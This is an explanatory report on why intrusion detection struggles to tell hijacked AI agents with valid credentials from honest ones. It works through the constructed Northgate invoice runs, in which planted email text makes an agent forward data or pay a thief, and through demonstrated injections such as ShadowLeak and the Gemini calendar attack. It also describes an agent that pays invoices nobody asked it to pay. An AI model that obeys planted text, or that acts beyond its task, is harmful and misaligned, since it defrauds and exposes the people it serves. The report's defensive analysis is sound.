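# Telling Malicious Intent from Legitimate Action in AI Agents That Hold Valid Credentials

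## What does it mean for an attack to live in an agent's reasoning?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and making tool calls in a loop. A tool call is a request to outside software that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as a payment tool with a sum and an account. Companies give each agent its own passwords, keys or tokens so that mail servers and banks will accept its requests. Anyone who can get text in front of the agent, for instance by sending it an email, may be able to change what it does. Any resulting theft or leak happens through the agent's own tools under valid credentials, which the receiving system accepts as genuine no matter who is using them. Security staff who later read the logs see a known account taking actions it is allowed to take.

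Engineers built intrusion detection, the monitoring of computers and networks for signs of attack, largely to catch malicious programs and stolen passwords. A hijacked agent, one whose actions serve an attacker because of something it read, involves neither. It is hard to distinguish from an agent doing its job.

### The agent loop

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, defines an agent as a system built on a language model that takes in its surroundings, keeps track of where it is over many turns, carries out plans, and changes things through tools or messages to other agents. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2025), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, credit an early framework called ReAct with the working blueprint, a repeating cycle of thought, action and observation. The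 version that Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, describe runs roughly like this, with the credentials added at step 4:

1. The user types a request. It joins the system prompt, in which the developer has described the tools and set rules for the agent, in a running document that engineers call the context.
2. The software around the model sends the model the whole context. Besides the request, this holds everything the tools have returned so far, so this is the step at which the agent reads its emails and web pages.
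3. The model reasons. It generates text, often with some written deliberation, that ends in a tool call or a final answer.
4. The software carries out the tool call and attaches the agent's credentials, so that the outside service will accept it.
5. The service returns a result, the software adds the result to the context, and the cycle goes back to step 2 until the model gives a final answer.

The ordered record of all this (request, material read, written reasoning, tool calls, results) is the trace.

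Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, compress steps 2 and 3 into one line:

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, Tr_{t-1}, M_t)$$

The action $a_t$ is a sample from the output of the model $f$, given the user's prompt $p$, the earlier actions and observations $Tr_{t-1}$, and the agent's memory $M_t$. When the agent opens an email from an outsider, the email's text becomes part of $Tr_{t-1}$. This gives the outsider some influence over $a_t$ without altering $f$, $p$ or the machine that runs the agent.

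Standards bodies have mostly focused on step 4. A draft published in July through the IETF (2026), which develops the internet's technical standards, treats the agent as one more piece of running software. The agent needs an identifier and credentials so that tools and services can authenticate it and then decide whether to authorise its requests. If it acts for a user, the user has to delegate authority to it. NIST, the American standards institute, likewise wants agents to have identifiers, credentials and entitlements bound to the user or system that operates them. These checks establish who is calling and what that caller may do, but they don't examine step 3, where the model decided to make the call.

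Common practice is looser than the drafts. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) describes a default set-up in which the developer issues the agent one broad bearer credential (a token that works for whoever presents it), the agent passes it unchanged to its tools and helper agents, and the model's own reasoning decides whether an action is allowed. Dantuluri and Sundi warn that a hijacked model would then grant access. They examined four widely used frameworks and standards for building agents. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen had no built-in way to limit what an agent may do, and the Model Context Protocol had a partial one. This is unsurprising, because the frameworks do not claim to be authorisation systems. Both researchers work for a company that sells such controls, and they ran only LangGraph, relying for the rest on the frameworks' code and the protocol's specification.

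### One channel for instructions and data

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, uses an older attack to explain why an email can steer a model. In SQL injection, someone types a database command into a field on a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. A language model has no such separation because its context is a single sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model works in, and it only predicts the next one. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it. Developers can train the model to prioritise the user's words, or they can label text that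 comes from elsewhere. Both make an attack less likely to succeed, but David C doubts that anyone will fix prompt injection as fully as programmers fixed SQL injection.

Developers also cannot solve the problem by having the agent disregard every instruction in outside text, because many tasks consist of following such instructions. Siu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website. The agent should obey the recipe's command to bake at 350°F, even though a stranger wrote it. An invoice is an even clearer example, because it is an outsider's demand for money and the agent's job is to act on it.

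Indirect prompt injection is an attack placed in content the agent reads while working, rather than in its user's request. The planted text can contain a new instruction for the agent (instruction injection) or false information that the agent relies on to do its original task (data injection).

Choi and colleagues put the difference in symbols. Let $I$ be the legitimate instructions, $D_T$ the data that a tool generates itself and the agent can trust (the sender field of an email, say), $D_U$ the data that outsiders can write (the body of the email), and $D_A$ the attacker's text, which always arrives inside $D_U$. An instruction injection succeeds when

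$$LLM(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx LLM(I \| D_A, (D_T, D_U))$$

so that the model behaves nearly as if the attacker's text had been part of its orders. In their data injection the attacker's text lands somewhere else:

$$LLM(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx LLM(I, (D_T \| D_A, D_U))$$

Here the model keeps its original instructions but treats the attacker's text as trusted data. One example is an email whose body contains brackets and quotation marks arranged to look like the start of a second email, from a sender the user knows. A conventional program would treat those marks as plain text, but a model may treat even garbled ones as a real boundary between emails, so the forgery doesn't have to be exact.

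That is a narrow definition of data injection, since it requires a disguise. More broadly, the term also covers a plain false statement in the body of an email, with no forged structure around it. Defences against instruction injection may not work against data injection. In Choi and colleagues' tests, agent defences that stopped almost every instruction injection let through up to half of the disguised data.

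### The confused deputy

The pattern is older than language models. Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Users who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in its own file in SYSX, so the staff gave it a licence to write in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One day a user named the billing file as the place for his debugging output. The compiler had a licence for SYSX, so the operating system let it open the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

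Nobody had broken in, and the licence was genuine. Hardy argues that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the staff who licensed it, and had no way to specify to the operating system which authority it was using for a given file. He finds fault with each of the obvious repairs. If the compiler blocked all writes to SYSX, users with a legitimate reason to put output there could not do so. If it blocked only certain files by name, such as the billing file, someone would have to extend the list whenever a new sensitive file appeared.

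His own remedy is the capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and carries the permission to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing records would have no capability for those records.

An accounts agent that reads mail is in much the same position as the compiler. In *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), the two masters become the human operator and whatever remote text the agent retrieved last. *DelegateGuard* (2026) likewise describes the agent case as the classic problem, now triggered by text the user asked the agent to read. Dantuluri and Sundi list this problem first among their threats and summarize it as "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

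But a language model makes the problem worse in several ways. The Tymshare user was a real customer whose authority the compiler properly carried, whereas the writer of a planted email has no standing with the agent. *Silent Egress* (2026) says that the ambiguity is traditionally about which party the deputy serves, but with an agent it is about what the rightful party intended. The attacker also has far more influence over what happens. The Tymshare user could supply only a file name, and the compiler would only write debugging output to that file. Text in an agent's context can affect which tool the agent uses, with what arguments and in what order, and the attacker can phrase it in endless ways. David C therefore advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent has.

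He also thinks the remedy has changed. Programmers can repair a classical confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends limits on the agent's actions that do not depend on the model. Hardy's capability is one such limit, and it would help an accounts agent that pays only pre-approved accounts. It helps less when the agent must learn from the mail where to send money.

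(Some writers use the term for something else. For Siu and colleagues, a confused deputy is an agent that fetches everyone's salaries for an employee who has no right to see them. There the user is the one overreaching, and no planted text comes into it.)

OWASP, a non-profit organisation best known for ranking software risks, calls the newer problem Agent Goal Hijack. It is the first entry, ASI01, in the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, which OWASP (2025) published on 9 December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), the post that introduced the list, illustrates the entry with hidden prompts that made AI office assistants silently leak data.

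### A constructed example: the Northgate invoice

In this constructed example, a company runs an accounts agent with its own mailbox and its own access token for the company's bank. The agent has four tools, which let it search mail (returning the full text of matching messages), open an attachment, forward a mail folder, and send a payment. An employee types, "Pay this month's invoice from Northgate Supplies." The invoice is for €4,180.

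In run A nothing is amiss. The agent finds the invoice, reads the account number on it and pays.

Run B contains an instruction injection. Someone has added a command to the invoice for the agent to also forward the supplier folder to an outside address. The agent pays Northgate correctly, then forwards the folder.

Run C is a data injection in the wider sense. The invoice is genuine, but an outsider has emailed the mailbox claiming that Northgate has a new account number. The search returns this email along with the real messages, and the agent pays €4,180 to the outsider's account.

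In run D, an outsider has stolen the agent's bank token and uses it to send the same €4,180 to the same false account, without any agent taking part.

| | Run A (honest) | Run B (instruction injection) | Run C (data injection) | Run D (stolen token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call 1 | Search mail: "Northgate Supplies" | Search mail: "Northgate Supplies" | Search mail: "Northgate Supplies" | none |
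| Call 2 | Open attachment: invoice | Open attachment: invoice | Open attachment: invoice | none |
| Call 3 | Send payment: €4,180, Northgate's account | Send payment: €4,180, Northgate's account | Send payment: €4,180, false account | Send payment: €4,180, false account |
| Call 4 | none | Forward folder: suppliers, outside address | none | none |
| Who makes the calls | the agent | the agent | the agent | an outsider |
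| Token the bank receives | the agent's, valid | the agent's, valid | the agent's, valid | the agent's, valid |

Run B differs from the honest run by one extra call, to a tool the agent is allowed to use. It is a small example of what Chu describes as harm that comes from a combination of authorised actions and not from any single one. Run C differs from the honest run only in the account number. If a supplier really had changed banks and written to say so, the agent would have made the same three calls, with a new number in the third.

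*SIEVE*, by Liang, Hu and colleagues, gives a hypothetical example that is even harder than run B. A user asks an agent to pay a bill, and a document contains both the correct account and an injected order to send a "service fee" to another account. The honest and malicious payments use the same permitted tool, follow the same sequence of steps and take their details from the same document.

The attacks in runs B and C take place in the agent's reasoning, because everything outside it works as designed. The employee's request is honest, the token is valid, and the mail server and the bank carry out properly formed requests. The attacker adds some text at step 2, and the damage begins with how the model interprets it at step 3. In run C, the reasoning need not be poor. A human clerk who believed the email would have paid the same account, and the agent's written deliberation might read as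 a sensible explanation of how to pay a supplier that has changed banks.

Siu and colleagues discuss a case similar to run C. A cooking assistant told to buy ingredients reads "use payment method ending in 9876" in a recipe and complies. They call this a violation because only the user should choose how to pay, though they grant that the purchase serves the user's task. Yet their formal definition excuses an instruction from an outside source whenever the resulting action serves the task, so under that definition the same purchase is secure. Run C raises the same problem because the agent's third call can be described either as paying Northgate's invoice, which serves the task, or as paying a thief, which does not.

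Run D is a different kind of attack, although the bank receives an identical payment order. The thief has stolen a token, and no model's reasoning is involved. Dantuluri and Sundi treat token theft as a separate threat with its own remedy, binding the token to the one piece of software entitled to use it. The bank would then refuse the payment in run D unless the thief could also impersonate the agent's software, which was enough to make a stolen token work in their test. Binding alone would not stop run C, where the order does come from the agent. In OWASP's list, run D is closest to ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse, and run B is a clear case of Agent Goal Hijack. The name "Agent Goal Hijack" fits run C awkwardly because the agent's goal never changes.

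### Overreach without an attacker

An agent can also do something nobody asked for when there is no attacker. Suppose the accounts agent, while searching for this month's invoice, finds two older Northgate invoices that look unpaid and pays those too, because it infers that the employee would want the account cleared. Its credentials permit the payments, but its authority, meaning what the user and the company have allowed for this task, does not cover them. Siu and colleagues give a similar example in which the cooking assistant, sent to buy ingredients, adds a new skillet to the basket because the recipe recommends a particular brand of pan. They class this as task drift because no outside source commanded the purchase.

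OWASP's nearest entry for an overreach is ASI10, Rogue Agents, though Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe it in terms of misalignment, concealment and self-directed action, which are more sinister than paying one bill too many. The company should respond to an overreach differently from an attack. After run B, it needs to find the poisoned invoice and keep its author out. Searching for planted text after an overreach would turn up nothing, and the company instead needs to define the agent's task more tightly.

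The two can be hard to tell apart. The recipe influenced the cooking assistant by recommending a pan. If it had contained the words "buy this pan", the assistant could have made the same purchase by following an outsider's instruction. A list of tool calls would show the skillet purchase in both cases.

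## Why does intrusion detection see nothing unusual?

An intrusion detector compares a record of activity, such as a log of sign-ins or of programs starting on a computer, with a list of known attacks, a profile of past behaviour or a set of written rules. All of these comparisons depend on what the log contains, so none of them can detect an attack that leaves the log unchanged.

### Signatures, profiles and rules

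Signature detection raises an alarm when activity matches a known attack pattern, such as a fragment of a malicious program or a network address that a criminal group has used before. Runs B and C contain only ordinary language to match. A company could search its incoming mail for typical injected commands, but attackers can reword them, and real suppliers also write to say they have a new account number. Even for attacks made of code, Wagner and Soto (2002) considered signatures so easy to evade with small variations that they left them out of their study, *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*.

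Anomaly detection raises an alarm when activity departs from a norm, so it doesn't need a list of known attacks. Dorothy Denning set out the classic version in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She hypothesized that break-ins and other abuse show up as abnormal patterns in a computer's audit records. Each record in her model has six fields: who acted, what they did, what they did it to, any error that resulted, the resources used, and the time. The detector builds a profile of each user from these records and compares new activity with that profile.

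One of her statistical tests is easy to apply to the accounts agent. The detector keeps the mean and standard deviation of some quantity and raises an alarm when a new value lies more than $d$ standard deviations from the mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most $1/d^2$ of normal values lie that far out, whatever the shape of the distribution, which is 6.25% for $d = 4$. If the agent's payments average €4,000 with a standard deviation of €600, a detector with $d = 4$ accepts anything from €1,600 to €6,400, so the payment of €4,180 passes in all four runs.

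Denning wanted to catch insiders as well as intruders. She expected that an employee who was leaking documents might log in at unusual times or send data to a remote printer he did not normally use. Her model can therefore, in principle, detect abuse of a valid account, as long as the abuse changes some quantity in the profile. Run C changes such a quantity only if the designer chose to log the receiving account, rather than just "the bank", as the thing acted on.

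Specification-based detection is a form of anomaly detection in which a person defines the norm instead of having software learn it. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Brian Golumbeck of the security firm Optiv recommends this for agents. The company sets each agent's scope and either blocks anything outside it or asks someone to decide. A rule against forwarding mail outside the company would catch run B. A rule allowing payments only to approved accounts would catch run C, but it would also stop the first payment after a supplier really changed banks.

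*AgentShield* (2026) applies rules like these at the point where the agent calls its tools. It combines an allowlist of argument values with fake tools and planted credentials, whose use signals that an agent has been hijacked. The evaluation used 176 attack prompts in four languages on four models. The approach assumes that such attacks can usually be detected because a hijacked agent will do something an honest one would not.

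### The invoice, layer by layer

Verma (2026) argues in *The Clean Attack Problem* that the most dangerous AI-assisted attacks may set off no alarm at all, because each step looks normal on its own. Verma is an engineer at the security company Palo Alto Networks, and his post is an opinion piece with one case study. The Northgate runs allow a more careful test of this claim, although a constructed one.

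Companies usually run several detectors at once, each on its own kind of record. Endpoint monitoring watches the programs on a computer. Central log analysis collects logs from many systems in one place and applies rules across them, and user-behaviour analytics uses the same logs to build a profile of each account, much as Denning proposed. Suppose that the agent runs on a company server, that the company also runs its own mail server, and that it has paid Northgate's real account before. Suppose too that the bank reports its sign-ins and payments back to the company, and that the thief in run D works from a computer elsewhere. The layers would then hold roughly this:

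| Layer | Run A (honest) | Run B (instruction injection) | Run C (data injection) | Run D (stolen token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login system | Agent's token, from the company server | Same as A | Same as A | Agent's token, from an unfamiliar address |
| Endpoint monitoring | Agent program contacts the model, the mail server and the bank | Same as A, with one more request to the mail server | Same as A | Nothing |
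| Network monitoring | Encrypted traffic to those services | Same as A, plus outgoing mail to another mail server | Same as A | Nothing |
| Central log analysis | Search, attachment, payment to a known account | Same as A, plus a folder forwarded to an outside address | Same as A, except that the account is new | Payment to a new account, with no search or attachment before it |
| User-behaviour analytics | Fits the profile | First forward to this address | First payment to this account | New location, new account, missing steps |

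The login and endpoint rows, where companies look for stolen passwords and malicious programs, contain almost nothing that distinguishes a hijacked agent from an honest one. Agents make requests like the extra one in run B whenever they need to repeat a search. The extra mail is hardly more suspicious at the network level, because a company's mail server contacts unfamiliar servers all day.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tests an example of the endpoint problem, though it studies agents that employees run without permission, not hijacked ones. The evaluation paired an agent with a "behavioural twin" that ran the same script with the same shell (the program that carries out typed commands) and made the same pattern of connections, but to different remote services. Any rule based on behaviour alone had to flag both or miss both. A detector that also checked whether the remote address belonged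 to a language model provider flagged only the agent. In the Northgate runs even that difference is missing, because the honest agent and the hijacked one contact the same model, mail server and bank.

Verma's claim fails further down the table. Run D is the easiest to notice, because the login comes from the wrong place and the payment arrives without the search and opened attachment that normally precede it. Run B leaves a clear entry in the mail server's log if the log includes the recipient of a forwarded folder. Run C is the hardest to notice, because its only trace is one unfamiliar account number. If the bank reports only the sum and the time, run C looks the same as run A in every row.

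That last possibility is realistic. Paul Reid of the security company AttackIQ told IT Brew that many organisations lack the means to monitor how data flows through them, which makes an agent's actions harder to follow. Verma is closer to the truth about such organisations. But his case study, the 2023 attack on MGM Resorts, does little to support the general claim. The attackers persuaded a help desk to reset credentials and then worked through other people's accounts, which resembles run D more than run C. Verma also cites no logs to show that this activity looked normal.

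An attack can also leave a visible difference without being recognisable as an attack. An honest change of banks leaves the same entry in the central log as run C. If the agent overreaches and pays the two older Northgate invoices as well, the log shows three payments instead of the usual one, which is a bigger anomaly than run C even though no attacker is involved.

### Valid accounts

Security staff knew about intruders with valid credentials long before there were AI agents. MITRE, an American non-profit, lists the technique as T1078 in ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attackers' techniques. *Valid Accounts* (2017, last revised May 2026) describes attackers who obtain an existing account's credentials and use them to enter a system, stay in it, gain further rights or avoid detection. The Carbanak group, for example, used bank employees' credentials to send itself millions of dollars. Some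 attackers deliberately use no malware, because legitimate access makes them harder to notice.

The catalogue now includes cases involving AI. In a breach of Mexican government systems, the attacker had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, log in to the victims' machines with compromised credentials. The agent worked for the attacker from the start under someone else's identity, and for the victims the breach was a faster version of run D.

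MITRE's *Detection of Valid Account Abuse Across Platforms* (2025) lists signs a defender can look for, including logins outside working hours, from an unexpected country or by an unusual method. It also lists repeated failures of multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of the password) and "impossible travel", where one account logs in from two distant places within a short time. Some checks cover activity after the login, such as whether a service account starts unexpected programs. Most of these signs depend on a mismatch between the account and the person or machine using it. A thief may connect from a place, at a time or with a device that is unusual for that account.

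A hijacked agent produces no mismatch, because the token's rightful holder sends it from the right server at the usual time. The preventive measures MITRE recommends, such as multi-factor authentication and blocking logins from outside the company's own addresses, would let runs B and C through for the same reason. MITRE also notes that attackers like to use the accounts of people who have left an organisation, since the former user is not there to notice anything strange. In run C the agent is present and makes the payment itself, but it has accepted the false account number and so has nothing to report.

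The agent also lets the attacker skip the preliminary steps that often give an intruder away. In IT Brew, Jon Baker, also of AttackIQ, advises defenders to look at what happened before and after an attempted access, because an intruder usually has to secure a foothold, gain extra privileges or move between machines before reaching anything valuable. This helps in run D, where someone had to steal the token first and may have left traces on the server that held it, but it helps less in run C, where the only earlier step was an email.

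Li (2026), in *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, calls this the problem of the "hijacked authorized agent" and analyses it for supercomputing centres. In Li's example, a researcher asks an agent to find out why a job failed in project A, and a poisoned log file leads the agent to read project B's data. The researcher belongs to both projects, so the operating system records a permitted read by a permitted user. The read falls outside the debugging task, but the system has no record of the task's limits. Li has not yet measured any attacks of this kind.

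### The limit on any detector

How well a detector can do with a given log has an exact ceiling. Let $P$ be the distribution of log records from legitimate runs, meaning how often each possible record occurs, and let $Q$ be the distribution from hijacked runs. The total variation distance between them measures how far apart they are. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) gives the standard definition:

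$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

A yes-or-no question about a log record, such as "Is the receiving account new?" or "Did the agent forward anything?", has the answer yes for some fraction of legitimate runs and some fraction of hijacked ones. The distance is the largest difference between those two fractions across all possible questions. It is 0 when both kinds of run produce each record equally often, and 1 when they never produce the same record.

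A detector that works only from the log amounts to one such question, namely "Does this record trigger the alarm?" Let $A$ be the set of records that do. The detection rate is then $Q(A)$ and the false alarm rate is $P(A)$, and since no question can produce a gap larger than the distance,

$$Q(A) - P(A) \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

If the distance is 0.05, a detector with a false alarm rate of 1% catches at most 6% of attacks. Flagging 1% of runs at random would catch 1% of attacks.

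A distance that small can arise naturally. For example, a company's agent might mostly pay freelancers for the first time, so that 95% of its honest payments go to new accounts. All the hijacked payments go to new accounts too. If nothing else in the log differs, the best test is whether the account is new, and the distance is 100% minus 95%, or 0.05. A detector limited to 1% false alarms can't reach the 6% ceiling here. It can only flag about one in every 95 payments to new accounts at random, which catches about 1% of the attacks. To reach the ceiling, a detector would have to flag every payment to a new account, which would catch all the attacks but also flag 95% of honest payments.

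A detector can always reach the ceiling at some false alarm rate, though perhaps not at one a company could tolerate. *Information-Theoretic Thresholds for Planted Dense Cycles* (2024) uses the standard result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which implies that the smallest possible sum of the false alarm rate and the miss rate is exactly $1 - \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$. For the freelancers' paymaster, that sum is 0.95.

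Suppose a company pays the same suppliers every month, and only 2% of its honest payments go to new accounts. The distance becomes 0.98, and flagging every new account catches every run C with a false alarm rate of 2%. How many of the alarms are real depends on how rare attacks are. If the company leaves the account number out of its logs, and nothing else differs between the runs, the distance drops to zero.

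A better detector for the same logs therefore cannot exceed the ceiling, because a larger model or a cleverer statistical test is only another way of choosing $A$. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) gives the same inequality for software that monitors agent-written programs, and adds that the limit covers everything the monitor receives, including any reference records of normal behaviour.

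Experiments by Cao and colleagues illustrate the point, although they concern program failures, not attacks. The researchers had AI agents write programs to play the arcade game Seaquest, along with checks that should raise an alarm if the program stopped working. When the researchers changed the game's rules, the checks missed 52% of the resulting failures, and no adjustment of the alarm threshold made them usable. Giving the checks additional relevant relations from the same execution records, with the programs unchanged, reduced the misses to 3.7%. Adding irrelevant relations left them at 50%. The records therefore already contained evidence of most of the failures that the original checks missed.

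Much of the useful evidence about agents never enters the security logs. A richer log could include the task the user set, the text the agent read before acting, and the origin of each argument in a tool call. In run C, it would show that the account number came from an email, not the invoice, and who sent that email. An honest change of bank and a fraudulent one, which look identical without this information, might then differ in the sender's address. (An attacker who had broken into Northgate's real mailbox would remove that difference.) Li makes the same point about investigations after the fact. Account records and access lists can't show what a task was for unless the agent, or the software running it, recorded the purpose and linked it to the later actions. Even a complete log of the agent's actions doesn't show whether a given action followed from the user's request or from planted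 text.

The ceiling applies to a single record, but evidence can add up over many. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), a paper on software for spotting machine-written essays, cites a result that reliable detection takes on the order of $1/\delta^2$ independent samples when the distance is $\delta$. At a distance of 0.05, that is roughly 400 runs. This could help against an attacker who skims small sums for a year, but not against the thief in run C, who needs only one payment.

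### Attacks that resemble normal work

So far $Q$ has been fixed, but an attacker can move it towards $P$. Wagner and Soto (2002) studied this in detectors that learn a program's normal sequence of system calls, the requests it makes to the operating system, for instance to open a file. They showed that an attacker who knows how the detector works, and roughly what it has learned, can disguise an intrusion so that its record falls within the normal profile. They confirmed this by adapting an existing attack program until a published detector called pH no longer detected it.

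The attacker in their account is still limited to harmful sequences that the detector would accept at some point, so a more precise profile leaves the attacker less room. The same applies to agents. If the accounts agent has never forwarded mail to an outside address, run B will stand out however the attacker words the instruction. An agent with a narrow, repetitive job is easier to watch than a general assistant that might reasonably do anything.

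Two other observations by Wagner and Soto apply even more directly to run C. First, nearly all the detectors they knew of ignored the arguments of system calls, so opening a harmless file and opening the password file produced the same record. Later researchers built detectors that also learn the usual values of arguments, and a detector of that kind could notice a new account number. Second, Wagner and Soto pointed out that an attacker might make a program compute wrong results without changing its system calls. They saw little that a detector could do about this, but took some comfort that the harm to the rest of the system appeared limited. That reassurance doesn't extend to an agent with a payment tool, because its wrong result can be a payment to a thief.

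The disguise has also become much cheaper. In 2002 the attacker had to study the detector and rebuild the attack to suit it. The person who writes the false email in run C needs to know nothing about the company's monitoring. The agent is still doing its usual job, so it produces the normal-looking record without any help. (How far an agent's reasoning lies from the system calls that a detector records is a further difficulty for anyone building a baseline.)

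### Learned detectors outside the laboratory

The total variation limit is the best any detector could achieve, and real detectors have mostly done worse. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why researchers had published so many anomaly detectors based on machine learning while so few networks used them. They argued that machine learning is good at recognising things similar to examples it has seen, whereas an anomaly detector has to recognise something new as bad after training mostly on normal activity.

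Errors also matter more in intrusion detection than in online shopping. A customer can ignore a bad book recommendation, but each false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack may do far more damage. Network traffic varied enormously even without attacks, and realistic data for training and testing were scarce, so laboratory results were a poor guide to performance elsewhere. These findings concern network traffic, but the behavior of an agent that takes on different work every day seems likely to vary at least as much.

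They also described a "semantic gap" in which an anomaly detector reports that something is unusual, while the operator wants to know whether it is an attack. The experiments of Cao and colleagues provide a recent example. Besides the checks that the agents had written, they tested a general monitor that learned the usual range of many statistics from 20 normal runs. In Seaquest it missed only 5% of the failures and almost never raised an alarm while the game stayed the same. But it also raised an alarm in 69% of the cases where the researchers changed the game in ways that the program could handle, so it was poor at telling harmful changes from harmless ones.

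A business changes all the time as suppliers move banks and staff give their agents new kinds of work, and a monitor of this sort would flag each change. An analyst who receives the alert "first payment to this account" still has to find out whether Northgate really changed banks, probably by phoning someone there on a number that didn't come from the email.

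## What have real incidents left in the logs?

Since mid-2025, companies have disclosed many intrusions through stolen credentials, and AI agents carried out some of them. Documented cases of planted text hijacking an agent are much rarer, and the best-known are demonstrations by researchers. The distinctions in the Northgate example are enough to classify most of these cases, but the largest was an overreach for one company and a break-in for another.

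### Hijacked agents

In 2025, the security company Radware demonstrated ShadowLeak, an instruction injection much like run B. It targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that searches the web and, with the user's permission, their Gmail. Radware's researchers planted an instruction in an email. When the user later asked the agent to go through the inbox, it collected personal details from other messages and sent them to a web address the researchers controlled.

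In run B, the company's own mail server sends the folder and can log the outside address. ShadowLeak left the customer no such record. Deep Research runs on OpenAI's servers and the data left from there, so the outgoing request never passed through the customer's devices or networks. Gmail's records would show an approved application reading mail, as it does every time the user asks for research. Only OpenAI could have recorded both the incoming email and the outgoing request. Radware reported the flaw and OpenAI fixed it before publication, so it is unknown whether OpenAI's monitoring would have noticed a real attacker.

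Miggo Security, another security company, demonstrated a similar attack on Google's assistant Gemini in January 2026. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with an instruction in its description. Later the victim asks Gemini an ordinary question about the day's meetings. Gemini reads the invitation, follows the instruction, and writes a summary of the victim's private meetings into a new calendar event, which the attacker can then open.

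Here the data never leaves Google Calendar, so there is no suspicious connection for a network monitor to detect. The calendar's record shows a new event created by the victim's assistant under the victim's account, and people routinely ask assistants to create events. A detector could flag this one as suspicious only if it had data showing that the user had merely asked a question, or that an outsider could read the event.

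Microsoft (2026) found a related weakness in a tool that runs Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, inside GitHub projects. An agent that processed untrusted text could expose the secrets that a project's automated build process uses. Like the other two findings, this one concerns what an attacker could do.

None of these cases is a data injection. If run C succeeded, the company might never record it as an attack on an agent. It would discover that it had paid a false account because of a fraudulent email, a mistake human clerks have made for years, and would probably file the loss as supplier fraud.

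Google scanned public web pages for instructions planted for AI agents and found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though it found no sophisticated campaigns. The rise is fast, but it is better evidence of attackers' interest than of the number of hijacked agents, because a planted command does no harm until an agent with useful tools reads it and complies. The scan also misses private emails and calendar invitations, which were the channels used in the ShadowLeak and Gemini demonstrations.

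### Stolen credentials

Stolen credentials have produced far more real victims. Many recent attackers use ARTEX, an open-source tool for penetration testing, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. A GitHub user published it in July 2026. According to Cybersecurity360's *Artex*, the operator sets a goal, one agent breaks it into milestones, a planning agent hands out short tasks, and worker agents carry them out with ordinary hacking tools. The planner issues more tasks after each discovery. Like the coding agent in the Mexican breach, these agents serve the attacker from the start, so an ARTEX intrusion with a stolen credential is a version of run D.

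Microsoft disclosed the best-known example in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, an AI agent searched public GitHub pages and found a client secret, the password an application uses to identify itself. The agent used it to sign in to Microsoft's identity system as a service principal, an account for software. Five minutes after the search began, the agent was retrieving data from the victim's Azure Key Vault, a store for passwords and keys. Its first batch of requests to the vault had failed because they used the wrong version of the vault's interface. About 28 seconds later, it successfully sent corrected requests with the same credentials.

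The five-minute figure comes from one intrusion and is not an average, as Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out. Accounts also differ on which tool the attackers used. The Help Net Security article comes from GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, and attributes the intrusion to ARTEX. Cybersecurity360 says that Microsoft attributed it only to agentic software in general. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) does report that attackers used ARTEX to search GitHub for application secrets, and that agents then acted inside the victims' systems through the compromised applications.

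The victim's sign-in log would show a successful login by a known application, which, according to GitGuardian's article, would not trigger controls tuned for failed logins. The failed vault requests are more promising evidence, because an application that has run unchanged for months seldom starts requesting the wrong version. A detector with a profile of that account might have flagged the errors, which would have given a human responder 28 seconds before the requests began to succeed.

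Other ARTEX attacks were extremely noisy. Between 10 and 14 October 2026, Storm-0940, a group Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state, ran a password spray (trying likely passwords on many accounts). The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* cites Microsoft's figures of more than 151,000 failed logins on 327 accounts at eight organisations, peaking at 2,900 a minute. That averages about 460 failures per account, which any login monitor should notice.

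Microsoft says that Storm-0940, despite the noise it made, quickly gained lasting, privileged access at many organisations, several times in under three hours, though most of its targeting failed. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖*, a Japanese summary of Microsoft's analysis, describes intruders who added their own credentials to an application and then gave it the role of Global Administrator. Few companies assign that role often, so a simple rule could flag each assignment.

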